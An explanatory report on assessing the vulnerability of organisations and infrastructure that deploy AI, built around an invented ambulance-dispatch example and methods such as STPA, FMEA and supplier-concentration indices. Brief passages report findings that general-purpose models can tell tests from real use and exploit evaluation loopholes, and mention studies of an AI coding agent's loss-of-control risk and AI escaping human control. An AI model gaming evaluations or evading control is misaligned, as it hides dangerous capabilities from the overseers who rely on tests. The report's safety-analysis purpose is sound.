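# Assessing the Vulnerability of the Systems into Which AI Is Deployed

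## What is being assessed, and why testing the model is not enough

The host system of an AI tool is the organisation, sector or infrastructure that uses the tool, together with its people, suppliers and rules. Assessing a host system's vulnerability means working out who would suffer if the AI failed, how badly, and how well the people in charge could recover. A model evaluation, by contrast, tests what an AI model does on given inputs, outside the setting where people will use it. AI developers routinely run model evaluations. Studies of host systems are much rarer, although the harm an AI system does depends on both the model and the host system.

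An invented example shows the difference. Twelve regional ambulance services each use an AI tool that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and dispatchers send the next free ambulance to the caller at the top of the list. Each service takes 1,000 calls a day, 50 of them life-threatening. Before going live, each service tests its tool on recorded calls with known outcomes, and all twelve tools pass, each putting 98 percent of the life-threatening calls in the top urgency band.

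That result is useful because it suggests that each service will see about one under-ranked emergency a day (2 percent of 50). But it doesn't show what happens to that caller. It also doesn't show whether a person rechecks the calls near the bottom of the list, whether the twelve tools would all miss the same kind of caller on the same morning, or whether enough dispatchers still know how to rank calls by hand if a tool stops working. Running more recorded calls through the model will not answer these questions, because the answers depend on how the control room operates and what the contracts with suppliers say.

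### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and coping capacity

Researchers who study floods and earthquakes have terms for this problem. A United Nations working group defined disaster risk as potential loss over a given period, "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". The four terms apply to AI as follows.

| Term | Meaning | In the ambulance example | What the accuracy test reveals |
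| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | A state or event that can lead to harm | A dispatcher acts on a wrong ranking | How often the ranking is wrong on recorded calls |
| Exposure | The people, assets and functions that a hazard can reach | Callers, and the hospitals that receive them | Nothing |
| Vulnerability | The conditions that make what is exposed likely to suffer harm | Nobody rechecks low-ranked calls; two people cover the night shift | Very little |
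| Coping capacity | The staff, equipment and procedures available to absorb a failure and recover from it | Dispatchers who can rank by hand; spare ambulances in the next region | Nothing |

UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017), a glossary entry from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines exposure geographically, as the people, housing and other assets in hazard-prone areas. With AI, exposure depends on connection rather than location. If an ambulance service's AI tool has a fault, a service 400 kilometres away that runs the same tool may be more exposed than a neighbouring service that doesn't use it.

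Two typhoons described in PreventionWeb's *Exposure* show why exposure needs its own entry. Both were Category 5 storms in the north-west Pacific in late 2013. Lekima peaked at around 240 kilometres per hour and had no impact on people or assets. Haiyan, a month later, peaked at 315 and affected 11 million people. Haiyan was stronger, but the impacts differed so much because only Haiyan had people in its path.

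PreventionWeb also gives the usual shorthand, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The formula shows that risk is zero if any factor is zero, but it is poorly suited to calculation because the factors seldom have measured values or common units. The UN working group acknowledged that potential losses are often hard to quantify, and claimed only that one can assess and map them "in broad terms at least".

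Coping capacity is missing from that formula, and specialists disagree about where it belongs. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) covers the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people or systems more susceptible to a hazard, and refers readers elsewhere for the factors that help them cope. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, note that many analysts include capacity in vulnerability. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, separate the two but acknowledge that they overlap. They considered a sharper distinction, defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if nobody responded at all, but dropped it because it would be very hard to apply. The separation is still useful to a risk manager because the two need different fixes. A service lowers its vulnerability by redesigning how dispatchers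 use the ranking, and raises its coping capacity by training and paying for people who can work without it.

In the ambulance example, again with invented numbers, the northern and southern regions use tools with identical test scores. In the north, an experienced call-handler rereads every low-ranked call within two minutes and catches nine in ten of the emergencies the tool ranked too low. The south has no such check. About 37 under-ranked emergencies a year go uncaught in the north, and 365 in the south. A model with half the error rate would still leave the south with more than 180, while adding the north's check to its present model would leave about 37. Nine in ten is a generous assumption about human checking, but even a checker who caught six in ten would reduce the south's misses more than the better model would.

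Zanotti and colleagues make a similar point using real types of AI system. For an AI that looks for skin cancer, most of the concern is the hazard, since a single misdiagnosis can kill. A recommender system, which picks the videos or products a user sees, does little harm in any one instance, but it reaches almost everyone online, so the concern is exposure. When social robots care for older adults or work with children, their errors are mostly breaches of manners and few people are involved, but the vulnerability of those people raises the risk. A developer who tested only for wrong outputs would rank the three systems quite differently from someone who assessed hazard, exposure and vulnerability together.

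A model evaluation can provide some information about vulnerability as well as hazard. Breaking results down by accent or language can show which callers the tool serves worst, but not how many of them live in the region or whether a relative usually phones on their behalf.

Even as a measure of hazard, the test is less informative than it seems. It uses past calls, and a heatwave or an epidemic will change what callers describe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) notes that the worst behaviour found in an evaluation is typically only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. For tools built on general-purpose models, there is a further problem. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for such models to distinguish tests from real use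 and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. It is unclear how much this matters for a task as narrow as ranking calls, but it weakens the case for accepting a passing score in place of a study of the control room.

### Common-cause failures and cascades

So far each service has failed alone. The host system is more than a set of twelve separate control rooms because services can also fail at the same time, in two ways.

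In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together for a shared reason, such as relying on the same model or supplier. Suppose one company supplies all twelve tools and sends out an update that ranks a certain description of chest pain too low. Within the hour, all twelve services begin to miss the same patients, though none of the services has affected another. In a cascade, the failure of one part causes failures in others that depend on it. Suppose a single tool crashes. The queue in that region grows, calls overflow to the neighbouring region, and the neighbour's ambulances cross the boundary to answer them, until callers in their own region start to wait.

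Cascades and common-cause failures require different defences. A cascade needs a link to spread along and usually takes some time, so a manager can cut the link or add a buffer, such as a rule that no region lends out its last five ambulances. Such a rule does not protect against a common-cause failure, which does not spread along a link. Protection against that requires independent alternatives, such as a second supplier or a manual procedure that does not rely on the software.

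People most often confuse them when thinking about redundancy. Suppose each tool is down one day in a hundred, and each service counts on its neighbour for help. If the faults are unrelated, both tools will be down together on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If every outage comes from a cloud service that both tools use, they will be down together on one day in a hundred, or three or four times a year. These figures are again illustrative. Neither service could tell from its own outage record which situation it was in.

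A common-cause failure combined with a cascade is worse than either alone, because the common-cause failure removes the spare capacity that would have stopped the cascade. Eleven regions can help when the tool fails in one, but if it fails in all twelve on the same morning, no region can take the overflow, and the disruption spreads to hospitals and police lines that don't use the tool.

Failures also cascade across organisations in infrastructure that contains no AI. Winter Storm Uri struck Texas on 13–17 February 2021 and caused a failure in natural gas production. According to *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks*, the failure spread to gas-fired power generation, then to the wider grid, water distribution and the petrochemical industry. People died, and no single operator was responsible for the chain. Checking each operator's own equipment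 would not have covered the links between operators.

### Where the practice comes from

The practice of studying whole systems predates its use on AI. Safety engineers once listed how each component could fail and judged the safety of the whole plant from that list. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, trace that approach to industries that handled hazardous materials in constrained settings. Drawing on the engineer Nancy Leveson's work, they argue that it fails once software and people interact freely. The alternative, system safety, has a long record in aircraft flight control and nuclear reactor control. Financial supervisors came to a similar view after the 2008 crisis, when institutions they had examined one at a time got into trouble together. Governments then created bodies to watch the financial system as a whole,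 including the Financial Stability Board in 2009 and the European Systemic Risk Board in 2010.

AI researchers have been slower to assess the wider system. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected every safety evaluation of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) that they knew of up to 10 October 2023. They sorted the evaluations into three layers. The capability layer covers the model and its outputs, the human-interaction layer what happens when people use the system, and the systemic layer its effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. To study misinformation, for example, evaluators can measure how often a model states falsehoods, whether readers in a given setting believe them, and whether fact-checkers and other trusted sources limit the damage.

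Most of the evaluations were at the capability layer. Few examined human interaction or systemic impact, a shortage the group called the "context gap". The group suggested that company practice was part of the reason, since the announcements that accompany new models mostly report capability tests. The collection included only evaluations that the group knew of and that someone had already applied to generative AI, so it excluded studies of older hospital or grid software. It is also three years old, which is a long time in this field.

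Later work gives little sign that the gap has closed. In 2025, Gandhi and colleagues still described risk assessment before release as relying heavily and narrowly on model evaluations, which they saw as having limited power to predict risk. The Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026 after a May meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, has a short section on "system safety assessment". Bengio and colleagues define this as checking whether a critical system keeps working as intended despite human error, insider threats or the failure of individual components.

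They want such an assessment to cover how the technical parts interact, what processes and incentives the organisation has, how a deployment interacts with existing social, economic and political structures, and what emerges when several AI systems and people act on one another. To show why processes matter, they describe a company that discovers worrying behaviour in its own system. The company may escalate the finding and fix the fault, or play it down because other work seems more pressing, and the risk to everyone else depends largely on which it does.

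The Consensus says that audits of system and organisational safety are "not common" in AI, and that not every organisation that deploys AI has effective measures in place. This is the judgement of a large and well-placed group, but the Consensus gives no count. It also covers only general-purpose AI, which excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. A grid operator or a hospital may already do this kind of study under another name, and the Consensus does not show how many do.

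### Who can carry out an assessment, and in what order

Three kinds of organisation could do the assessment, leaving aside who has a legal duty to do it. The deployer, here the ambulance service, knows its own staff, shifts and procedures better than any outsider. But it generally cannot see what the other eleven services have bought, so it may never learn that a neighbour it relies on would fail at the same time. A sector regulator can ask all twelve the same questions and compare the answers. Only a government is likely to see across sectors and notice that the ambulance services, the hospitals and the telephone network all depend on one cloud provider.

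Weidinger and colleagues divided the labour similarly. They gave model developers the main responsibility for testing capabilities, thought application makers were best placed to study how people use their applications, and looked to governments and other third parties to assess systemic effects. They added that outsiders who know a high-stakes field may also be well placed to study how people in that field use an AI system. A deployer should therefore ask its supplier for test results, but should not expect the supplier to know how the deployer's staff work.

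Governments will find this assessment harder than it sounds. Gandhi and colleagues tried their framework on Australia, using public data on cyber, chemical and biological attacks. They identified weaknesses, such as in stockpiles for health emergencies, but could not say whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough and many of their sources only ranked countries against each other. They found no cybersecurity index detailed enough to use. A regulator with twelve ambulance services has an easier task, since it can ask for the numbers it needs and set its own standard, for instance that no life-threatening call waits more than a fixed time when the tool is down.

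In the UN terminology a disaster risk assessment identifies hazards and their likely frequency, analyses exposure and vulnerability, and then evaluates coping capacity against likely scenarios. An assessment for AI can keep that outline, but it has to look for shared suppliers early, because they determine which users a single fault can reach. The steps are these:

1. Draw the boundary of the host system and map what lies inside it: who acts on the AI's output, what the AI needs in order to run, and who depends on the service.
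2. Find the models, data, cloud services and contractors that several users share, and trace how a failure in any of them would spread.
3. Estimate how often many users will make the same error, which turns on error correlation, the degree to which two systems err on the same cases more often than chance would produce.
4. Check whether the staff, and the fallbacks for working without the AI, could absorb a failure of that size.
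5. Test the assessment against real incidents and exercises, then decide whether to change the deployment, limit it or stop it.

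## Drawing the boundary and mapping the system

A map of a host system shows who acts on whom, and what information they act on. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for drawing such a map and using it to find how accidents could happen. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when the people or software directing a process give a wrong instruction, or when a good instruction doesn't reach the process as intended. Both can happen while every component works as designed.

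In one example from the handbook, a rental company on the coast of Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device therefore disabled cars being carried on a ferry. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Neither the devices nor the ferries had broken, so a list of parts that might break would not have included the problem.

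### Applying STPA to the emergency-call service

The analysis starts with losses, meaning anything the system's stakeholders would find unacceptable. The invented ambulance service has two possible losses: a caller dies or suffers lasting injury that a prompt ambulance would have prevented (L1), and the public stops trusting the emergency number (L2).

Next come the system-level hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. Three will do here, and the time limit, like every figure in this example, is illustrative:

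- H1: a life-threatening call waits more than eight minutes for an ambulance (L1, L2).
- H2: a region has no ambulance free to send (L1, L2).
- H3: calls wait in the control room in no known order of urgency (L1, L2).

This use of "hazard" is narrower than the earlier one, which included a dispatcher acting on a wrong ranking. In STPA, that is a possible cause of H1. Leveson and Thomas do not name components in hazards because doing so too early narrows the search. A team that writes down "the tool ranks a call too low" will look for faults in the tool and may overlook other reasons a call could be left waiting. They also advise combining hazards if the list grows beyond about seven to ten.

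Each hazard can be rewritten as a constraint that rules it out, such as "life-threatening calls must get an ambulance within eight minutes". Another constraint covers failures of the first, requiring somebody to notice when such a call has waited eight minutes and to send help.

The analyst then draws the control structure. Instructions run down from those with authority to those they direct, and feedback runs back up. A small control structure can fit in a table.

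| Who acts | What they do | What they hear back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier | Updates the tool | Crash reports |
| Service manager | Sets staffing, writes procedures | Monthly response times |
| Shift supervisor | Switches the room to ranking by hand, and back | A light showing that the tool is running |
| Dispatcher | Sends ambulances | The tool's ranking, the caller's words, the crew's position |
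| Ambulance crew | Treats the patient | The patient's condition |

Even this rough version shows that the crew learns within minutes whether a ranking was right, but nobody higher up the table hears about it.

It may be unclear whether the tool's ranking is information for the dispatcher or an instruction. On paper the dispatcher decides, so the ranking counts as information, but if dispatchers always follow it, it is in effect an instruction. According to Leveson and Thomas, misclassifying the ranking seldom changes the results much, because the later search for bad information finds the same problems as the search for bad instructions.

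The analyst now asks how each instruction could lead to a hazard. Someone could fail to give it, give it when they shouldn't, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or keep it up too long. Leveson and Thomas call these unsafe control actions and claim that this list of four types is provably complete.

| Instruction | Not given | Given wrongly | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
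| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dispatcher sends an ambulance | Sends none to a heart-attack patient although one is free | Sends the last free ambulance to a sprained ankle while a heart-attack patient waits | Sends it after the eight minutes have passed | Does not apply: the order has no duration |
| Supervisor has staff rank calls by hand | Leaves the tool in use while it ranks chest pain too low | Orders hand ranking when the tool is sound and only two people are on shift | Orders it an hour after the errors begin | Goes back to the tool before the supplier has corrected it |
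| Supplier installs an update | Holds back a correction for a known fault | Installs a version that ranks chest pain too low | Installs it in all twelve services before trying it in one | Does not apply |

Each entry must state the circumstances that make the action dangerous, since sending an ambulance is only dangerous in some situations. These must be the actual circumstances, even if the person believes something different at the time. An entry stays on the list even if a safeguard exists, because STPA is deliberately a worst-case method. For example, the northern region's call-handler, who rereads low-ranked calls, may be off sick.

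The last step is to write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about. Take the supervisor who leaves the tool in use while it ranks chest pain too low:

- Her screen shows a green light, so she thinks the tool is working. The light shows only that it is running.
- Crews keep finding heart attacks among the low-ranked calls, but they record them in notes that go to the hospital.
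- The written procedure tells her to switch to hand ranking if the tool stops, and it hasn't stopped.
- A neighbouring service spotted the fault at breakfast and told the supplier, but had no reason to tell anyone else.

STPA also covers ways a correct instruction could fail. She might order hand ranking and not get it, because neither person on the night shift has done it for two years.

More accuracy testing would not reveal any of this. Several of the remedies need few resources. For example, crews could radio the control room whenever a low-ranked patient turns out to be critically ill, and the supervisor's procedure could list three such messages in an hour as a reason to switch.

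Scenario writing also depends more on the analyst's imagination than any other part. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposed a more formal structure for it, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to help reviewers look for gaps. For human controllers, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists the usual things to check: missing or late feedback, a mistaken idea of how the system behaves, and errors or omissions in procedures and spoken instructions.

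### What other methods find, and what they cost

Many organisations already use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The analyst lists the steps of a process or the functions of its parts, asks how each could go wrong, and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood, and for how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number. With invented scores, a crash of the ranking tool might get 8 × 3 × 1 = 24, because everyone would notice at once, while ranking chest pain too low without anyone noticing might get 9 × 4 × 9 = 324. These numbers help rank the failures, which STPA does not do, but they don't measure risk. Because FMEA examines the parts one by one, it can easily miss problems that arise from how they interact.

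Fault tree analysis works backwards from one bad event through the combinations of failures that could produce it, and can estimate the event's probability. The estimate is only as accurate as its assumptions about which failures are independent. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the aircraft's smoke-clearing system. Leveson and Thomas argue that such probabilities suit parts that fail at random, and that software and people don't fail this way.

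Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to find dangers that build up through everyday variation in how work is done, without any single failure. For example, as call numbers rise, the northern call-handler's two-minute recheck slips to three minutes, then five, and by winter it happens only on quiet nights, though nobody decided to drop it. An STPA table would have an entry for a late recheck, but FRAM is better suited to showing how workload, staffing and habit combine to make it late. It requires an analyst who knows how people actually do the work, which written procedures seldom show.

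Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They have spent years promoting the method, and their handbook deliberately omits references, directing readers to workshop presentations instead.

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) gives a more modest picture. It applied both FMEA and STPA to an image-generating product used by professional artists. Across the three points analysed, FMEA produced 47 failure modes and STPA 47 unsafe control actions: 22 and 22 for the preparation of training data, 14 and 16 for the image model combined with its content filters, and 11 and 9 for an artist's use of the product. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours with either method, in addition to workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 developers and evaluators.

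The equal totals don't mean much, since the team stopped long before its lists were complete and the same person led both sets of analyses. Both methods found that a filter could remove new English words used mainly by particular social groups. STPA also found two organisational problems: one team sent its filtering requirements to the product team too late, and the product team never saw the results of the output filter. Those two findings should matter more than the totals to a risk manager looking for weaknesses in an organisation. Still, this was one product, and none of the analysts had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

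*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods on a harder case, an AI coding agent working inside a generic AI company. The methods are STPA, FRAM and Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a relative of STPA that checks a system's governing documents for missing roles and feedback. The paper leaves out FMEA and fault trees, mainly because a gradual loss of control may have no triggering event and no failed part.

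STECA revealed about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in what AI companies and regulators had published. For example, the documents named someone who could expand the agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. STPA, which began from six losses and eight hazards, showed how slow monitoring can make a sound intervention useless. FRAM showed how routine variation can make safeguards less independent. The three sets of findings overlap little, which is a reason to use more than one method. The study relied on public documents, so it could not check whether the missing roles exist inside any real company. The ambulance service can ask the same question about authority. It should be able to name the person on the current shift who may turn the tool off, as well as whoever approved it, which it will already know.

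Standard STPA may also start too late in the development of systems that learn from data. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extends the control structure back to data collection and model training, and compares the result with standard STPA on a car's automatic emergency brake. An ambulance service that buys a finished tool can't do this itself, but it can ask which regions' calls the supplier trained on.

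The main complaint about STPA is that it takes too much labour. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes it as dependent on experts, too slow for rapid software development and beyond the training of many developers. Language models can do some of the drafting, but using them introduces new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool that carries out STPA, and found hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports emailed before errors are resolved.

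Most deployers can sensibly combine STPA to map the system, FMEA scores to decide which findings to tackle first, and some FRAM-style observation wherever a safeguard depends on habit. Rismani and colleagues suggest starting STPA before FMEA, because interactions between parts are often harder to change than the parts themselves.

### Where to draw the boundary

Leveson and Thomas draw the boundary around whatever the system's designers have some control over. Engineers at a nuclear plant can control a radioactive release, but not the wind that may carry it towards a city. For someone deploying AI, control includes what they can require by contract. The ambulance service can't rewrite the supplier's model, but it can insist on a week's notice of every update, so the update process belongs on its map.

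The boundary therefore depends on who commissions the assessment. Carlucci and colleagues drew theirs around the company, arguing that including harm to society as a whole would make the analysis too diffuse to act on. That boundary is reasonable for a single operator, but a regulator looking for what the twelve services share needs a wider one.

Within the boundary, the map starts with the AI system's deployment context, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define as its intended use case together with the environment in which it runs. The map would change if an ambulance dispatch tool sent crews itself instead of suggesting a ranking of calls, or if it served an island with two crews instead of a city with forty. They also recommend that the assessor list what the AI can do in that environment and what it has permission to do, cut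 the permissions to the minimum the task requires, and examine how failures could spread through connected systems, whether or not those systems use AI. Their concern was AI escaping human control, but the same questions apply to a narrow tool. For example, if the ranking tool can also close calls, the map should include that ability.

Project teams tend to forget the parts of the system around the model. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* covers the data coming in, the tools the AI can operate, the accounts and permissions people use to reach it, the machines that host it, and what happens to its output. It also covers "glue code", the software that connects the model to everything else, and claims that most real-world failures begin there. The guide gives no figures for this and deals mainly with security, so the claim is better treated as a reason to inspect the glue code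 than as a statistic. In the control room, glue code passes each call's transcript to the tool and puts the ranking on the dispatcher's screen. If the tool takes too long to respond and the code puts the unranked call at the bottom of the list, a dying caller will be left waiting even if the model is perfectly accurate.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four levels at which AI can create risk for a whole system. Each level suggests something to look for beyond a single control room.

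- Single model: many users rely on one model, as when all twelve services run the same tool.
- Multiple models: different models fail together because they share training data or design. Two rival suppliers might both have trained on the same archive of recorded calls.
- Model and platform: the AI sits inside a large platform and a feedback loop forms. A call-handling platform might retrain the tool on dispatchers' past decisions, which followed the tool's own rankings.
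- Model and institution: an institution builds the AI's output into its decisions. The health authority might station ambulances where the tool reports most emergencies, and so leave fewer near the callers it tends to under-rank.

More than one level can apply to the same tool. Hacker and colleagues judge whether a risk is systemic by the scale of the damage, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether the harm is irreversible, and whether complex connections let it spread. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced general-purpose models, which it identifies largely by the amount of computation used in training. Regulators applying that standard might overlook a small model that every ambulance in a country depends on.

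### When to stop adding elements

The obvious objection is that such a map has no end, because everything eventually connects to everything else. The supplier has suppliers, the cloud service needs electricity, and the power station needs gas.

An assessment needs to cover only the part of the world that bears on its losses. Two of the handbook's requirements, that every unsafe action trace back to a listed hazard and that the boundary follow control, together give a workable rule for what to include. An element belongs in the map if its misbehaviour could cause one of the hazards and if knowing more about it could change something the assessment's owner does. If an element meets only the first condition, assessors should record it as an assumption and not analyse it further.

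The telephone network gets one box on the map because it passes both tests. Calls don't arrive if it fails, and the service could pay for a second line. The power supply to the telephone exchange passes the first test, but the only thing the service can do about it is buy the same second line, provided that line runs through a different exchange, so the power supply goes on the list of assumptions. The factory that made the exchange's switches adds nothing to the map or the list.

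The first map of the ambulance service can also leave out detail, and it should fit on a page. Leveson and Thomas need only one controller, one instruction and one controlled process to begin, and they treat a whole flight crew as a single box until there is reason to separate the pilots. An analyst can add detail to the "supplier" box when a scenario depends on what happens inside it.

The objection still has some force, because applying the rule takes judgement, and nobody will go on to study an element that was wrongly excluded. Rismani and colleagues warn that results can differ drastically with the chosen scope. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw a different structure and find different hazards, and they see the methods as a way to make such judgements open to audit. So the assessment should list each exclusion and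 the reason for it. It also helps to have two people draw the first map separately, because a difference between their boxes shows that at least one of them has assumed something the other hasn't.

A rule based on control also biases every organisation towards leaving out whatever someone else is responsible for. Exclusions that several services share, such as a cloud provider that none of them can influence alone, should therefore go to the regulator.

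### Signs of a bad map

A reviewer who knows little about ambulances can still spot a poor map, most quickly by checking for feedback. If all the arrows run downwards, from managers to staff and from staff to software, the map shows how the system should work but not how anyone would learn that it isn't working. Leveson and Thomas have reviewers take each responsibility in turn and ask what its holder needs to know to carry it out. Feedback that reaches someone with no power to act on it is nearly as bad as none. Arrows labelled only "status" or "commands" are nearly as bad too, because they can hide that nobody has decided what information will flow.

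Missing feedback can look like a fault in another part of the system. At the University of Graz, the pedals of a flight simulator kept breaking, although identical pedals in the real aircraft did not. The simulator's software left out the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. Inspecting only the pedals would have led to strengthening them instead of correcting the software.

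Another warning sign is a map that shows a single control room connected to a single supplier, because it covers the project but leaves out the host system. The map should include the supplier's other users, even if only as one box marked "eleven other services", with a line showing how news of a fault would travel between users. Often no such route exists, which is itself a finding. Identifying the shared suppliers behind that box requires a separate inventory.

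The people on the map also show who drew it. Project teams tend to include themselves, the supplier and a typical daytime user. The ambulance map should also include the night shift, agency staff who have never taken the tool's training course, the contractor who maintains the telephone system, the crews, and the hospital staff who are first to discover that a patient was sicker than the ranking indicated. Rismani and colleagues found the late filtering requirements only because they had put two separate teams on the map. If everyone on the ambulance map attends the same weekly project meeting, the analyst should spend a night in the control room before moving on to the unsafe actions.

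## Finding shared suppliers and tracing how a failure spreads

One service's map can show the other eleven only as a box. Filling in that box requires an inventory that lists, in the same format for all twelve services, everything each one needs to keep its tool running. The regulator is best placed to compile it, and EU law already requires banks to keep similar registers of their technology suppliers.

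### Listing dependencies layer by layer

A purchasing record usually names only the company that sent the invoice. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) is a review of research on AI security in critical infrastructure, written for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It defines an AI supply chain much more broadly, as everything an operator needs to build, deploy and run the system. That includes the training data and the people who label it, the model, the software libraries around it, the hardware, the cloud provider and the channels that deliver updates.

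Six layers are enough for a first inventory. The findings in this one are invented.

| Layer | What to ask each service | What the regulator finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | Which product ranks the calls, and who can change it remotely? | Three vendors, with nine, two and one services |
| Model | Which model does the product run on, and which version? | The two larger vendors build on the same general-purpose model |
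| Data | What did the vendor train on, and what live data does the tool need? | All three products look up callers in one address database |
| Cloud | Whose computers run the tool, and in which data centres? | One provider and one group of data centres for all twelve |
| Telecoms | Which lines bring calls in and carry data out? | Two carriers, whose cables share a duct in four regions |
| Contractors | Who tests, installs and maintains the tool? | One firm tested all three products before purchase |

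Each layer can fail while the others work. In October 2025 an automated clean-up at Amazon Web Services (AWS) deleted the network addresses of a database service in Northern Virginia, causing a disruption that lasted 14.5 hours, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a failure at the network layer. Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies, accidentally withdrew some customers' routes to the internet when it changed how it managed their addresses.

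Failures at the model layer can be harder to notice. Willison also recorded that three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic intermittently made its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September 2025. A fault like that produces no error message, so the light on the ambulance supervisor's screen would stay green.

An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) is a structured list of the components in an AI system, modelled on the parts lists that software companies keep. According to Thapa and colleagues, these lists establish where each component came from, whether anyone has altered it, which version is in use and which components depend on others. If one version of a model has a fault, a regulator with twelve of these lists could find the affected services in minutes instead of telephoning three vendors.

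The tools for making AI-BOMs are still immature, and Thapa and colleagues warn that operators cannot yet list all their dependencies. Operators often rely on components that a vendor controls and won't let them inspect. Even a complete list doesn't show that the system behaves safely, since a model whose components are all documented can still rank chest pain too low. The list also goes out of date at the next update, so the contract should require a new one each time.

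Shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without approval or documentation, does not appear in these lists, because a vendor compiles an AI-BOM for a product that somebody bought. A dispatcher might paste a caller's words into a public chatbot to translate them, even though the ambulance service has no contract with the chatbot's maker and has installed nothing. Thapa and colleagues worry mainly that staff will leak sensitive operational data this way. Shadow AI can also hide a shared dependency, since dispatchers in seven regions may have come to rely on the same chatbot, and none of their managers would know until it stopped working.

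Network logs will show some of this use, though not what people do on their own phones. Asking staff what they use, and promising not to punish them for the answer, will probably reveal more. If managers respond by banning the chatbot without offering another way to translate, the main effect will be that staff hide their use of it.

### Measuring concentration

With the inventory in hand, the regulator can measure how far the services depend on the same suppliers. A common measure, which economists call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, takes each supplier's share of the users, squares it and adds up the results. For the three vendors:

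(9/12)² + (2/12)² + (1/12)² = 0.56 + 0.03 + 0.01 ≈ 0.60

The index is 1.0 when all twelve services use one supplier and about 0.08 when each has its own. An index of 0.60 means there is a 60% chance that two services picked at random, with replacement, use the same supplier.

At the cloud layer the index is 1.0, because all twelve services run on one provider. At the model layer it is about 0.85, because eleven services use one model and one uses another. A single cloud outage would stop all twelve tools, which together handle 12,000 calls a day, 600 of them life-threatening. A regulator who counted only vendors would see some diversity despite this shared dependence.

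Working layer by layer also shows where a remedy would not help. If the regulator persuaded three services to leave the largest vendor for the smallest, the vendor index would fall from 0.60 to 0.39, and a bad update from the largest vendor would reach six services instead of nine, but the switch would not reduce the damage from a cloud outage.

A high index is not always bad, because a large vendor may test its updates better than a small one. Spreading the services across small vendors could then bring more failures, each reaching fewer places. For ambulances that is often preferable, since neighbouring regions can cover for one or two that are affected, but not if the small vendors' tools fail in ways that nobody notices.

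The index also leaves out how badly each user needs the supplier. Two services with the same cloud provider count equally, even if one can rank calls by hand for a day and the other for less than an hour. The regulator should record beside each index how long each user could work without the supplier.

### Tracing how a failure would travel

The inventory shows where a failure could start. To trace how it would spread, the analyst returns to the map and identifies what each link carries, how fast, and what buffer could slow or stop the failure. The times here are invented.

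| Link | What it carries | Time to arrive | Buffer | First sign of trouble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor to nine tools | A faulty update | Ten minutes | None | Crews find critically ill patients among the low-ranked calls |
| Cloud provider to twelve tools | Loss of service | Seconds | Ranking by hand | The rankings disappear |
| One region to its neighbour | Overflow calls | Half an hour | A rule against lending the last five ambulances | The neighbour's queue grows |
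| Ambulance services to hospitals | Patients who arrive late and sicker | Hours | Spare emergency beds | Emergency departments fill up |

The analyst then compares how long the failure takes to arrive with how long people need to stop it. Thapa and colleagues argue that the second time should be measured from the start of the unsafe behaviour until somebody has contained it. That includes noticing the problem, confirming it, finding a person with authority to act, acting, and checking that the action worked. AI security research usually reports how accurately or quickly a detector works, which covers only part of that time.

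The faulty update is a good test because it arrives quickly and unnoticed. Suppose it ranks chest pain too low, affecting a quarter of life-threatening calls. Each service takes about two life-threatening calls an hour, so each ranks one such patient too low roughly every two hours. Crews radio in when they find one, and the supervisor switches to ranking calls by hand after three messages in an hour.

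That rule hardly works for a single control room. At this rate, three cases would fall in the same hour only about one hour in sixty, so the alarm could take days to sound. If the nine services pooled their messages, the third case would occur after about 40 minutes. If crews took another 40 minutes to reach low-ranked patients and the nine control rooms took 20 to switch over, the fault would last about 100 minutes and affect about eight patients.

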